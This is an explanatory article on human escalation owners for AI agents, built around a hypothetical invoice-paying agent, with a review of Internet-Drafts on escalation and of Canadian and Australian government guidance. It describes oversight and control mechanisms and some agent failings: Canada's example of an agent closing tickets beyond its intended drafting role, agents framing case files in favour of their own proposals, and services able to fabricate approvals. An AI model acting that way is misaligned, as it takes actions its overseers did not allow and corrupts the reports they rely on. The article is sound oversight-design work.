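# Human escalation owners for autonomous AI agents

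## What an escalation owner is

An escalation owner is the person an organisation designates to decide cases that an AI agent should not settle alone. The agent does its routine work without asking anyone. When a case is at or beyond the limit of what the agent is allowed to decide, or can decide sensibly, the case goes to the escalation owner, and the agent takes no action on it until the owner answers.

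An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that acts through tools to reach a goal with limited human supervision. Tools are outside functions that the system can call, such as a database search, an email account or a payment service, and they distinguish an agent from a chatbot. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, generative AI may describe a course of action, while agentic AI can attempt to carry it out.

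Whoever builds or deploys an agent decides how much it does before it turns to a person. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. For example, a highly capable agent can be instructed to consult its user before every action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple job. So an agent has an escalation owner only if someone set it up to have one.

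Escalation means that an agent, or software monitoring it, refers a case to a person, who decides it. Engineers sometimes use the word more broadly. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), which describes a design for controlling agents while they run, uses "escalate" to mean routing a decision to a higher authority and suspending the agent until that authority responds. The authority can be a human, an agent with broader permissions or an external workflow, whereas an escalation owner is always a human.

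The cases that call for escalation are boundary cases. The three most important kinds are conflicts between policies, unusual transactions, and unexpected states of the systems the agent works with. Two other classifications give the reason an agent must stop. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed protocol for work that people and agents share, lets an agent decline to act under labels such as policy conflict, insufficient evidence or authority boundary. *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), an Internet-Draft, which is a working document by a single author with no standing as a standard, lists actions outside the agent's authorisation, actions for which policy requires a human however able the agent is, and cases in which the agent reports too little confidence. Classifying cases by what the agent encountered is more useful for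 working out what the person then has to find out.

### An agent that pays 2,000 invoices a day

Suppose a company has an agent that pays 2,000 supplier invoices a day. It matches each invoice against the purchase order and the delivery record, looks up the supplier's bank details, picks a payment date and instructs the bank. The agent handles nearly all invoices without human review, because checking them all at two minutes each would take about 67 hours a day.

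People were reviewing only the exceptions in automated work before AI agents existed. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), from the Australian state of New South Wales, gives invoice routing by fixed rules as its example of traditional automation, where a human designs the rules and reviews the exceptions. An agent handles less structured work, with free-text documents and branching steps, so its designers can foresee fewer of the exceptions.

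A policy conflict can arise when one company rule requires the agent to pay early whenever a supplier offers a discount, and another requires it to hold all payments to a supplier in dispute. Suppose an invoice offers 2% off for payment by tonight, but the purchasing department has been arguing with the supplier for a month over a damaged delivery. The agent cannot follow both rules, and retrying would not change that. The company could add a rule that disputes always outrank discounts, but this might lead to a bad decision. The right decision depends on whether the dispute involves this invoice and whether holding back an undisputed sum would breach the contract, and neither of the original rules covers those questions.

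Telling the agent to "escalate special cases" also doesn't help. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) gives this phrase as an example of an instruction that leaves a model to infer a boundary the organisation never defined. The paper recommends attaching to each rule a testable condition under which the rule fails, without trying to list every exception. An escalation owner's decisions can supply these conditions. If she decides that a dispute over one delivery does not block payment for another, the company can write that into the rule, and the agent need not escalate that conflict to her again.

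An unusual transaction can look normal in most respects. The amount is ordinary, the order number is correct, and the company has used the supplier for ten years, but the money is going to a bank account that changed yesterday. A spending limit would not stop the payment, and a retry would send the money to the same account. A fixed rule could hold every payment to an account less than thirty days old, but it would not distinguish a supplier who switched banks from a fraudster who forged the change request. Honest suppliers would wait a month for their money if the company blocked all such payments, and the company would eventually pay a fraudster if it released them all. Somebody has to get the missing information from outside the company's systems, for example by calling the supplier on a number the company held before the change. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* similarly notes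 that an agent that can safely spot an invoice discrepancy may be unfit to change a supplier's payment details.

An agent can also meet an unexpected state, such as when the company's ledger shows an invoice as paid but the bank shows no payment. The bank may not have processed the payment yet, or may have rejected it, or a software fault may have written the ledger entry before any payment went out. Retrying the payment is dangerous here. ITWeb's *When AI starts making decisions, who is accountable?* describes a closely related case, in which a payment request times out and an automatic second attempt could pay the supplier twice. A fixed rule has to make the agent rely on one record over the other. If the agent relies on the bank's record, it may pay again while the first payment is still on its way. If it relies on the ledger, the supplier may never get the money. The agent should query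 the payment's status first, which will resolve many mismatches. A mismatch that remains after the query is the boundary case, and it needs a person who can trace the payment with the bank.

### In the loop, on the loop, and neither

Writing about human control of automated systems often uses the terms human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop. *Key terms*, a glossary from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), defines human-in-the-loop as a person reviewing inputs and outputs and making the final decision. The Government of Canada uses the term to mean that a person approves or corrects what the agent proposes at defined points in a workflow before it proceeds. Human-on-the-loop means that the system runs by itself while a person monitors it as a whole and intervenes when necessary. DTA's *Background* associates human-in-the-loop with advance approval of sensitive actions and human-on-the-loop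 with live supervision and the power to pause or override.

Referral by exception has features of both in-the-loop and on-the-loop oversight but doesn't exactly match either. A person in the loop at the invoice company would confirm every payment, or every payment of some type fixed in advance. A person on the loop would watch the payments as they went through and try to spot unusual ones. The escalation owner reviews only the cases that the agent or its monitoring software refers to her, and she has as much say over them as any approver would. She is effectively out of the loop for all the other invoices.

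If the agent fails to recognise the changed bank account as a reason to stop, the escalation owner never hears of it. A company that wants a check on missed cases has to add one, such as a monitor on the loop or regular sampling of completed payments. It may also need ordinary approval for some actions. DTA lists payments among its examples of actions for advance approval, so an Australian agency could hardly treat an escalation owner as a full substitute for an approver.

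### Four roles it is easy to confuse with this one

The approver confirms every action of a given type before it happens. If company policy requires a signature on each payment above €50,000, whoever signs is an approver, even if she is also the escalation owner for smaller payments that look wrong. The research literature does not always keep the two roles separate. The scale of Feng and colleagues runs from level 1, where the user operates the agent, to level 5, where the user only observes it. At level 4, the user is an "approver" whom the agent contacts only when it hits a blocker it cannot resolve. Those blockers include failure states and missing passwords, which is close to referral by exception, but also sign-off on consequential actions, which is approval in the ordinary sense. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, uses the same label. Software vendors also combine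 the roles. UiPath's *Escalations*, a documentation page for the company's automation product, uses "escalations" to cover validation before a tool runs, approvals and help with business exceptions.

The accountable owner answers for the agent's behaviour and outcomes overall. Digital NSW lists fifteen responsibilities for an agent's owner, including setting the limits of the agent's authority, monitoring its activity and keeping fail-safe plans. The list does not include deciding individual referred cases, and the guidance mentions "escalation contacts" separately from the owner. Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware drew the same distinction when she told ITPro that an executive who approves an agent's role is responsible for that design, while an employee who reviews one exception is responsible for the decision she is genuinely able to make. At the invoice company, the finance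 director might be the accountable owner and the accounts-payable manager the escalation owner, though in a small firm one person will often be both.

The technical operator has the important power to switch the agent off, but using it doesn't settle any case. If an engineer stops the invoice agent in the afternoon, the discount still expires at midnight, the suspect bank account is still in the files, and several hundred ordinary invoices now have to wait as well. At level 5 on the scale of Feng and colleagues, the user has only activity logs and an emergency off-switch, and so can end the agent's work but cannot answer a question from it.

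In customer service, "escalation" means transferring a conversation from an AI agent to a human, as in *AI escalation policy*, a glossary entry from Decagon, a vendor of customer-service agents. An employee then deals with the customer, and the agent usually drops out. An escalation owner, by contrast, may never speak to the customer or supplier, and her decision often goes back to the agent, which continues the work. UiPath has developers specify, for each possible outcome of an escalation, whether the agent continues or ends.

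The term "escalation owner" does not appear in the Canadian or Australian guidance. The Government of Canada refers to a clearly named accountable role, a "designated human owner" and a documented escalation path. DTA's *Whole of AI lifecycle* refers to human accountability and "escalation pathways", and Digital NSW uses the term "Accountable Owner". Technical documents do name the person who receives an escalation. Sato uses "human principal" and UiPath uses "escalation assignee". The government terms mostly describe somebody who answers for the agent and a route for problems. An organisation could adopt these terms on paper and still have nobody at the end of the route with the power to decide.

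### What the role needs besides a name

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a conceptual account of when a person overseeing an AI system reduces risk. On this account, the person needs causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. For an escalation owner, these conditions translate fairly directly into authority to decide, the means to pause the agent, relevant knowledge and time. An organisation also needs a stand-in for the owner.

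An escalation owner first needs the authority to decide the cases they receive. If the accounts-payable manager must ask the head of purchasing before she can release money to a disputed supplier, then the head of purchasing is the real escalation owner for such cases and should receive them directly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running agents that write software, says that owners who cannot stop, revise or narrow an action should be given authority before they are made accountable. Sterz and colleagues use the word "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to do something, such as a dead stop button or a workplace that ignores the overseer's input by default. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than participants who had one. This gives some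 experimental support for taking the problem seriously, but the findings are about how people felt and do not show that real authority leads to better decisions.

The person with the authority to decide should also be able to pause the agent, because one decision often affects others. Once the owner learns that the new bank account is fraudulent, she will want to halt any other payment to it in the same day's run, and perhaps all payments to recently changed accounts. If she has to file a request with the IT department first, the money may be gone. She should be able to stop one payment, all payments to one supplier, or the whole agent, because she would be reluctant to use a switch that could only stop everything.

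What counts as relevant knowledge depends on the case. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* proposes describing the human's role by the variable she has to judge as well as by her job title. At the invoice company, those variables are whether the company prioritizes a discount or a dispute, whether a change of bank account is genuine, and where a payment is. Few people can judge all three well, so an agent may need more than one escalation owner, each for a defined kind of case. Knowledge also fades, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cautions that being named in an escalation table does not preserve skill. A manager who has not processed an invoice herself for two years will be slower to notice what is odd about one.

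Organisations can work out in advance whether an escalation owner will have enough time by converting the agent's referral rate into cases per person. If the agent handles 2,000 invoices a day and refers 1% of them, the owner receives 20 cases, which take three hours and twenty minutes at ten minutes each. At 5% she receives 100 cases, nearly seventeen hours of work, and she will either fall behind or start approving cases without reviewing them properly.

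*Article 26* of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that deploy systems classed as high-risk to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Time might fall under "support", but the article omits intentions. Sterz and colleagues are right to include them, because a manager whose bonus depends on capturing discounts has a reason to pay the disputed supplier tonight, however competent she is.

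An escalation owner needs a stand-in because boundary cases, some with deadlines, arrive when the owner is ill or on leave. The Government of Canada asks for a designated delegate during absences and transitions. Sato goes further with a "designation chain", a list of people whom the system contacts in order until it reaches someone.

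## How a boundary case travels from the agent to the owner

An escalation has eight steps. The agent or other software detects a boundary case and holds the action. Software then assembles a case file and routes it to the escalation owner, who makes a decision. The agent resumes its work, or someone reverses what it has already done, and the system records the outcome. If the same kind of case keeps recurring, the organisation changes the rule behind it.

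Several published designs cover these steps, but none comes with evidence that it leads to better decisions. The most detailed is an Internet-Draft by Tom Sato of MyAuberge K.K., a company in Nagano, Japan. Sato published the first version on 10 May 2026 and the seventh revision on 5 September. The draft's formal standing is low, since the "Standards Track" status on its cover page is only what the author intends.

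No working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, appears to have adopted the draft. The IETF's record for Sato's June version lists an individual draft with no publication stream, and the September filename still begins with "draft-sato", whereas the names of adopted drafts normally begin with "draft-ietf". There may have been no suitable group to adopt it. In March, Jennings, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026) proposed in *AI Protocols* that the IETF work on agent protocols, including "Human in the Loop", but in early July the group listed on the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols* page still had no charter. The text of Sato's draft is also unsettled, because the sixth revision restored whole sections missing from the fifth, including the one on time limits.

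### Three sources of a trigger

A trigger can come from outside the agent, through software that sits between the agent and its tools and checks each proposed action against written policy before it runs. In Sato's design, this software can permit an action, refuse it or route it to a human, and the agent cannot switch it off. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar layer that checks each act against machine-readable legal instruments and sends a person only the cases those instruments cannot resolve.

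An outside rule, such as the thirty-day hold on new bank accounts, works even when the agent fails to detect a problem. But it catches only what somebody foresaw and expressed in terms the software can measure, so the hold would not stop a payment to a fraudster who changed the account forty days ago. Similarly, Blycha and colleagues note that neither a cap on transaction value nor a list of approved counterparties would stop a pricing practice that misleads customers.

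Outside rules can also hide a policy conflict. If the software lets any prohibition override a requirement, the rule against paying suppliers in dispute will block the discounted invoice. The discount will lapse at midnight, and nobody will learn that another rule required payment. The owner gets the case only if someone has written a separate rule that sends her this combination. A rule can detect an unexpected state by comparing the ledger with the bank's record before each payment, but only if someone thought to connect the two.

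The agent itself can declare that it is unsure. Under Sato's draft, an agent can attach a statement of its goal, reasoning and confidence to a proposed action. If it marks the action as needing a human, the case must go to one even when policy would have allowed the action. *CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025) describes a protocol through which people confirm an agent's decisions before they take effect. According to Sato, that protocol also depends on the agent choosing to ask. The *CHEQ* draft has since expired.

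Agents can catch cases that no rule covers because they read free text. For example, a supplier may write at the bottom of an invoice that the parties settled their dispute last week, and only the agent will have read it. However, an agent cannot flag a conflict it has not noticed. If it looked up the discount but never opened the dispute record, it may report high confidence and pay. A stricter confidence threshold would do little here, because the agent's confidence is based on the same incomplete information. Only experiments can measure how often agents notice such conflicts.

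Sato partly allows for this by requiring that the trigger classes for serious harm, legal violations and budget limits not depend solely on the agent's own signal. When an outside trigger fires on an action the agent expressed no doubt about, the system logs the discrepancy. A company could count these entries to learn which cases its agent overlooks, although a case that set off no trigger would not be logged.

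Blycha and colleagues leave the decision to escalate to a separate evaluator, which compares an act with standards written in ordinary language. The agent can neither suppress an escalation nor generate one. This prevents the agent from flooding the owner with cases, but it also discards whatever only the agent noticed. Sato instead limits how many escalations an agent can declare in one session, which seems the better trade-off for a company whose exceptions are often buried in emails and delivery notes.

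A monitor can detect problems that no single action reveals. Sato calls one version a proximity threshold. The company declares a value, state or pattern of events in advance, and reaching it triggers an escalation whatever the agent is doing. The invoice company might set a monitor to fire when the day's payments to recently changed accounts reach 80% of a limit. The company could also monitor the number of mismatches between ledger and bank. The owner would handle three mismatches in a day as separate cases, but forty probably share one cause, such as a software fault.

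Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends more monitoring where the stakes are high, where actions are hard to reverse, and where the agent has many ways to act, such as a free choice of tools. It also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that poorly calibrated monitoring either overwhelms people or misses critical failures. A monitor would rarely catch the clash between discount and dispute, since one such invoice barely changes any total.

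Sato lists ten trigger classes in all. Besides policy routing, the agent's declaration and the proximity threshold, they cover:

- a task that someone has suspended or abandoned, or that has failed
- a clash between the laws of two jurisdictions
- evidence of absolutely prohibited harm
- evidence of a legal violation
- a budget that the task will probably exceed, has nearly used up, or has used up (three classes).

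A conflict between two of a company's policies has no class of its own. It would have to reach the owner through a routing rule or the agent's declaration, unless the company defined an extra class for it, which the draft permits.

### What stops while the owner decides

Detecting a boundary case is of little use if the agent goes ahead anyway. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, design guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, distinguishes three tiers of action. In the "autonomous" tier, the agent acts freely, because little can go wrong and someone can undo the result. The "notify" tier is for moderate risks, where the agent proceeds and the operator receives a message about it. In the "approve" tier, which covers serious risks and anything irreversible, the agent waits until a person agrees. AWS recommends its own products for enforcing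 the tiers.

Only the approve tier makes actions wait. Read literally, it would cover all 2,000 daily invoices, because bank transfers are hard to reverse. The company would be back to 67 hours of checking a day unless it classified payments by their circumstances. The agent can autonomously pay an account the supplier has used for years, but the same amount to an account that changed yesterday has to wait. AWS wants only ambiguous cases to reach people, after automated filters have removed plain policy violations, but it gives no test for which irreversible actions are ambiguous.

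In Sato's draft, a session (one run of an agent under a given authorisation) is normally "inactive", meaning no escalation is open. A trigger makes it "pending", and it stays pending until a valid decision makes it "resolved" or the time runs out. The draft defines separate states for a time-out and for running out of people to contact. While the session is pending, the enforcement software rejects every call that would change anything, even one that policy permits. The agent may still read records and plan.

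This could stop too much work. If one session covers the whole day's payment run, one suspect bank account stops every other invoice. With 20 referrals a day and a half-hour wait for each, the agent would be idle for ten hours. Elsewhere in the draft, Sato allows separate escalations for separate "governed objects", such as individual bookings or invoices, each with its own state. The two provisions fit together most easily if each invoice has its own session, and a company with a high volume of work would probably have to set up its agent that way.

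How much to freeze depends on what else could have the same fault. The discount dispute concerns one invoice, so the agent should hold that invoice and carry on with the rest. A suspect bank account casts doubt on the other payments to it and on any other change that the same person requested. If the ledger marked an invoice as paid before any money left, every entry from the same software may be wrong, so it is reasonable to stop the whole agent until someone knows how far the fault extends.

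Stopping everything needs no diagnosis, which helps when nobody yet understands what went wrong. But it delays honest suppliers and gives an attacker an easy way to halt the company's payments. Sato acknowledges that anyone who can trigger an escalation can block work for as long as it lasts.

The freeze also has to cover actions related to the payment. The agent should not email the supplier that the money is on its way, mark the invoice as settled, or replace the old bank details with those of the suspect account. Otherwise, the owner would be deciding on a payment that the company's other records already showed as made.

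### The case file

The owner needs enough in front of her to decide without repeating the agent's work. AWS asks for a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the history of what the agent has done so far. Sato's request format includes the trigger, the agent's goal and stated confidence, the requested action, the current state of the record, and the actions that approval would open up. For the changed bank account, a useful file might contain:

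- the proposed payment: €18,400, due tomorrow, with a matching order and delivery record
- the reason for the hold: the supplier's account details changed yesterday
- the old and new account numbers, the original change request, and the name of the employee who entered it
- two other payments waiting to go to the same new account, worth €9,100 together
- the question to settle: did the supplier really ask for this change?
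- the supplier's telephone number as it stood before the change
- the options: keep holding, pay the old account, or pay the new one.

The question and the telephone number are the most useful items, and neither AWS's list nor Sato's general format has a dedicated field for them. A file that contains only the agent's account will tend to show an ordinary invoice, because the agent had no information that made it look unusual. The evidence about the change request should come straight from the company's records, not from the agent's summary.

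Framing is also a problem, since the agent may be describing its own proposal. When a file offers options, Sato requires between two and five, each with a plain statement of its consequences and a note on whether the company could undo it. The software may recommend at most one. By default it lists the options in random or alphabetical order, and it must describe them without evaluative or urgent language. Whoever delivers the file may not shorten it. These precautions are plausible, but Sato does not test whether they change what people decide.

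### If the owner does not answer

The file goes first to the owner and then, if necessary, along Sato's designation chain. Under the draft, the organisation sets each person's time limit, which must be at least 60 seconds. If the message cannot be delivered, the next person gets the case at once. If the time runs out, the software must notify the next person within 30 seconds. Each person may defer once, for no longer than the original limit.

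These limits have to fit the deadline of the case. Suppose the discounted invoice reaches the owner at 4 p.m. and the offer ends at midnight. If the owner, her deputy and the finance director have two hours each, the chain ends at 10 p.m. If all three use their full deferral, it ends at 4 a.m., after the discount has expired. A company could avoid this by setting a final time for the case as well as a limit for each person.

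By default, the draft's software prompts an owner after five minutes without activity, and after three unanswered prompts it treats her time as used up, however much remains. A manager who spends twenty minutes on a necessary call to the supplier could lose the case to her deputy. An organisation adopting this design would want a much longer interval, or an "I am working on this" button.

When a time limit expires, Sato lets the software pass the case on, suspend the affected record, end the session, or approve the action automatically. The organisation must choose among these outcomes in advance. Automatic approval is subject to a policy check and is unavailable for high-value actions and for cases that a policy rule sent to a human. If nobody on the list answers, the software can only suspend the record or end the session, and it suspends the record by default. For actions that need a person's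 consent to the use of their data, Sato states that a time-out never implies consent. AWS recommends secondary reviewers or "safe defaults" but does not define what makes a default safe.

An owner's silence should not count as consent in any boundary case. The agent or the software stopped because it needed an answer, and an owner who is ill or asleep has not given one. Treating silence as approval would also help a fraudster who submits a false change of bank details late on a Friday, when nobody is likely to answer before Monday. And the company's records would contain an approval that no one gave, which would make it hard to establish later who was responsible for any loss.

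Holding an action is not always safe. Delaying a payment that keeps a supplier's staff at work, or an instruction to a failing machine, may do more damage than going ahead. For such cases, the accountable owner can choose a different fallback beforehand, such as paying the undisputed part of an invoice. The agent then follows a standing rule that a named person has considered and can defend, rather than treating an unanswered message as approval. For the suspect bank account, the fallback should be to hold the payment over the weekend and let the other invoices proceed.

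### From the decision back to the work

Sato gives the owner six possible decisions: approve the action, approve it with constraints, redirect the agent to a different action, end the session, defer, or authorise more budget. In one of the draft's examples, a network-management agent needs to reroute traffic in a way that could breach a premium customer's service terms, and the duty engineer approves the change for other customers' traffic only. The accounts-payable manager could similarly approve payment of only the undisputed lines on an invoice.

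Sato offers "deny" only for two kinds of request made before an action, and a note in the draft leaves open whether it should become a general option. In other cases, an owner who wants to say "do not pay this, and carry on" has to phrase it as a redirection or end the whole session. A plain refusal is likely to be one of the most common answers from someone who reviews exceptions, so any practical design needs to offer it.

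Approval does not override policy either. After the owner approves an action, the software checks it against the rules again and blocks it if a rule prohibits it. This helps protect the company if someone has tricked or pressured the owner. But it also stops her from resolving a policy conflict when one of the policies is a flat prohibition. If the rule is "never pay a supplier in dispute", the payment won't go out even after she approves the discounted invoice. The company has to write her decision into the rule as an exception, for example "hold payments to a supplier in dispute unless the escalation owner has cleared the invoice".

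The approval should also cover one exact action. Otherwise the owner might approve a payment of €18,400 to one account, and the agent might send a different sum or use a different account when it resumes. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, has the approver sign a digital fingerprint of the action together with a one-time code and a period of validity. In Sato's design, the owner signs the case number and her decision but not the details of the action, so anyone relying on her signature must check it together with the signed case file. The software also rejects a second decision on a closed case.

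Circumstances can also change while the agent waits for the owner's answer. For example, the owner might approve a second payment at 9 a.m. because the first seemed to have vanished, when the bank had completed the first one overnight. The agent should therefore check the payment's status again immediately before acting. Sato's software monitors one such change during the wait. If somebody suspends or abandons the wider task, the software ends the session and cancels the outstanding requests.

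Sometimes the case reaches the owner after a payment has gone through, because a monitor fired late or the action was in the notify tier. None of Sato's six decisions reverses a completed action. Partnership on AI classifies financial transactions, deletion of data and sent messages as irreversible. After a payment, the owner's best option is usually to take new actions. The owner would ask the bank to recall the transfer, correct the ledger and warn the supplier, but might not get the money back.

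### The record and the next case

AWS asks organisations to log who reviewed each case, when they decided and why, and to monitor the length of the queue. Sato recommends also logging each notification, time-out and rejected decision, and keeping the log for at least fourteen months. Reviewers must give a written reason for ending a session and for approvals in medicine, aviation and nuclear work, but reasons are generally optional elsewhere. Making them optional is a weakness for an escalation owner, because the company needs her reasons in ordinary cases to improve its rules.

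It also matters who writes the record. According to *counter-sign* (2026), another Internet-Draft, approval is often a button in a chat tool or a flag inside one vendor's platform, and in many designs the service that requested the approval could also fabricate it. A log that neither the agent nor that service can alter would prevent this.

Blycha and colleagues describe how such a record could reduce escalations. They expect a machine-learning component to study the owner's past decisions and propose a rule change where she has consistently approved one class of act. Once she approves the change, similar cases can proceed without her. The component may narrow the agent's authority or send more cases to a human, but it may not widen that authority by itself. They have not yet tested the idea, and their architecture does not address the quality of the owner's judgement.

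Consistent approval is weak evidence on its own. If the manager has released all forty payments held because of disputes over a different delivery, that probably justifies the exception for such disputes, once the company has checked a sample for later trouble. If she has also released all forty payments to changed bank accounts, but called the supplier each time, her approvals don't show that changed accounts are safe, because her calls established that those forty were genuine. The company could automate contacting the supplier, using details it held before the change, but it should still hold the payment until the supplier confirms.

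## What Canada and Australia ask of government agencies

Canada and Australia both published guidance on AI agents in 2026. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets administrative policy for the federal public service, released its guide on 22 May. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) released an addendum to Australia's technical standard for AI on 4 June. Both governments want a human to be accountable for every agent and want agencies to document how problems reach people. However, neither text requires the person who receives a referred case to have the authority to decide it.

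The two governments differ on what an agent may do without a person's prior approval. Canada expects a person to confirm most actions that change something, which largely rules out agents that refer only exceptions to a person. Australia accepts an agent that runs by itself while a person monitors it. Both texts are less binding on agencies than their wording suggests, but each government also has binding rules that cover some of the same agents.

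### Canada: who owns the agent

The Government of Canada asks departments to state at the design stage who will receive escalated issues and how. It also asks for an accountable role, a documented escalation path and a delegate for absences. The first instruction is the closest the guide comes to requiring an escalation owner, but a department could satisfy it with a shared mailbox. Several people would then see a message about a suspect bank account, but none of them would be responsible for calling the supplier.

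Under the guide, a department should pause, reassign or deactivate an owner's agents when the owner leaves their role, the department or the federal government, unless it has explicitly handed the agents to another designated person. This includes personal agents, such as one an analyst set up to sort her own correspondence. Departments also need a way to pause an agent when nobody is sure who owns it.

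These rules matter for escalation because an agent without an owner can go on handling routine cases for weeks, and the gap shows only when it refers a case and nobody answers. Pausing the agent on the owner's last day forces the department to find a successor, although routine work stops in the meantime. The guide does not cover cases already waiting for the departing owner. If a manager holds a payment on Thursday and leaves on Friday, someone still has to decide on it the following week, so the handover should include her queue.

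Every agent also needs an external mechanism for pausing and disabling it, and a recovery plan for unintended actions. The guide does not specify who may use the mechanism, so a department could restrict it to IT staff and exclude the escalation owner.

### Canada: which actions wait for a person

The Government of Canada asks for a review or confirmation step whenever an agent's action changes the state of a system, for example by sending, publishing, approving, spending or updating records. The only exception is when "the expected impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivially reversible".

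An agent can skip confirmation only if an action is both low-impact and trivial to reverse. Adding a tag to an incoming email probably meets both conditions. A $40 bank transfer has a low impact but is not trivial to reverse. Changing a supplier's account number in a database takes seconds to undo but could send the next large payment to a fraudster. Rescheduling an internal meeting without confirmation is easier to justify, and the guide describes an agent that moves meetings within set limits and escalates the exceptions.

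If a federal department ran the agent that pays 2,000 invoices a day, every payment would need confirmation, and confirming them would take the 67 hours a day that the agent was meant to save. Making the agent very reliable would not help with the second condition, because a mistaken transfer is just as hard to recover when mistakes are rare. The department might still argue that rarer errors lower the expected impact of the agent's actions.

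An agency might get around this by confirming actions in bulk, because the guide calls for a confirmation step in the design but doesn't specify that a person must confirm each action separately. A finance officer could take out the 20 suspicious payments and confirm the other 1,980 together. That arguably satisfies the wording, but she would not have meaningfully reviewed the payments she confirmed. Like an escalation owner, she would be relying on the agent to have found the right 20, and she would be on record as having confirmed the rest.

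Agencies can still use referral by exception for work that changes nothing, such as reading, comparing and drafting. For example, the guide recommends an agent that checks applications for completeness, retrieves files, and automatically escalates ambiguous or borderline ones for immediate and full human review. Human decision makers also handle the files that the agent doesn't escalate, with its summary or recommendation available. They therefore see every file, and escalation determines how closely they examine it.

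Canada's approach suits rare, serious actions because it does not depend on the agent detecting its own mistakes, but it works less well for frequent, mostly harmless ones. The government seems aware of this, since it also asks departments to plan how much oversight an agent will need, who will provide it, and how to manage reviewer fatigue. It also warns that people under work pressure may start treating an agent's recommendations as decisions. A department that requires confirmation of every action but does not assign staff to do it would be following only part of the guide.

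### The agent that closed the tickets

The Government of Canada illustrates its advice with a hypothetical service agent that drafts replies to clients and routes their cases. The designers intend it only to draft, but in the ticketing system, some replies and routing actions automatically mark a ticket as resolved. During a surge in requests, the agent starts triggering these closures, so some clients receive incomplete service and employees have to reopen their cases.

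In the well-managed version, the team limits the agent to drafting and a short list of permitted actions. Any attempt to close a ticket, or to do something similar, pauses the agent and alerts the team. Employees have a one-click stop button and a tested way to reopen tickets. When the surge comes, the agent still triggers some closures, but employees notice quickly and reopen the cases.

This is an example of an unexpected state. The agent took a permitted action, and another system closed the ticket as a result. An instruction to "ask before closing a ticket" might not have helped, because the agent may not have recognised that its action would close one. Software outside the agent that checks the ticket's status would detect the closure whether or not the agent did.

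But nobody in the example decides a referred case. The alert goes to "the team", and the employees restore the tickets to their earlier state. An escalation owner would also have to decide whether the replies clients had already received were adequate, and whether the agent could keep drafting while someone fixed the ticketing system. The second decision is urgent during a surge, because pausing the agent leaves the staff with all the extra requests. The government made up the example, so it illustrates the advice but isn't evidence that the safeguards work.

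### What Canada wants departments to measure

The Government of Canada says departments should review escalation rates after deployment, along with error patterns, evidence of bias, user feedback and differences in outcomes between groups. It does not suggest what a good rate would be, and a change in the rate is hard to interpret by itself. If the invoice agent's rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, the company may have improved its rules, or the agent may have started to miss cases it should escalate.

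Another of the guide's suggestions would help to distinguish these. It recommends that human experts occasionally do the agent's tasks by hand and compare the results. Suppose they process 400 invoices and would query eight, but the agent referred only two of the same 400. The low escalation rate would then be a warning, though a department that reported only that rate might present it as a success.

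The government also proposes three figures that managers could use to show that safeguards work: time to pause, time to fix, and the number of affected cases. All three concern stopping an agent and repairing the damage. An escalation owner would also need to know how long referred cases wait for an answer and how often the answer is wrong.

### When Canadian rules become binding

The Canadian guide has no section on compliance and sets no penalties. The Government of Canada's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government*, an index of its AI policies, describes the guide as "practical direction". A few sentences in the guide use "must", such as those on training public servants and monitoring an agent's security and accuracy, but most of the points about escalation are simple instructions or use "should".

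The guide also tells departments to check whether the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a stronger instrument, applies. Departments that break the directive can face any measure that the Treasury Board considers appropriate and the Financial Administration Act allows. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers about 97 federal institutions and exempts some bodies, including the Canada Revenue Agency. It applies to systems that make or support an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Departments must follow it even in a pilot if the results contribute to decisions about real clients.

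The directive sorts systems into four levels by the impact of their decisions. In its 2023 text, systems at Levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, where the effects are serious and hard to reverse, the process must have specific points for human intervention and a human must make the final decision. Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The government's *Progress on AI in government* lists greater transparency, stronger senior accountability, and better testing and monitoring among the changes, but does not mention the rule on human decisions.

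An agent might handle permit renewals by approving routine ones and referring unusual ones to an officer. Canada's binding directive would not let the department use it this way at Level III, where a human has to decide every renewal. The directive would allow it at Level II, but the non-binding guide would still call for confirmation, because Level II decisions have moderate impacts and the guide gives approving something as an example of a change of state.

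Appointing an escalation owner also does not exempt a system from the directive. The Government of Canada applies the directive to partial automation, including cases in which an officer makes the final decision. It also includes systems that sort applications by complexity using criteria the machine has defined, and systems that examine a financial transaction to estimate the probability of fraud. An agent may therefore fall under the directive solely because it decides which files need an officer's attention. Checking that an applicant has filled in every mandatory field is not covered, because it takes no judgement.

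### Australia: monitoring as an alternative to approval

Australia's addendum deals with escalation mainly in two criteria. Under AGT.1.1, agencies must assign a human who is accountable for agents' decisions. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests that this should hold even when an agent decides by itself over many steps, and that agencies keep records that let an auditor trace an outcome back to what the agent did. It also suggests settling who is accountable for data from outside systems, which in the invoice example would include the bank's payment records.

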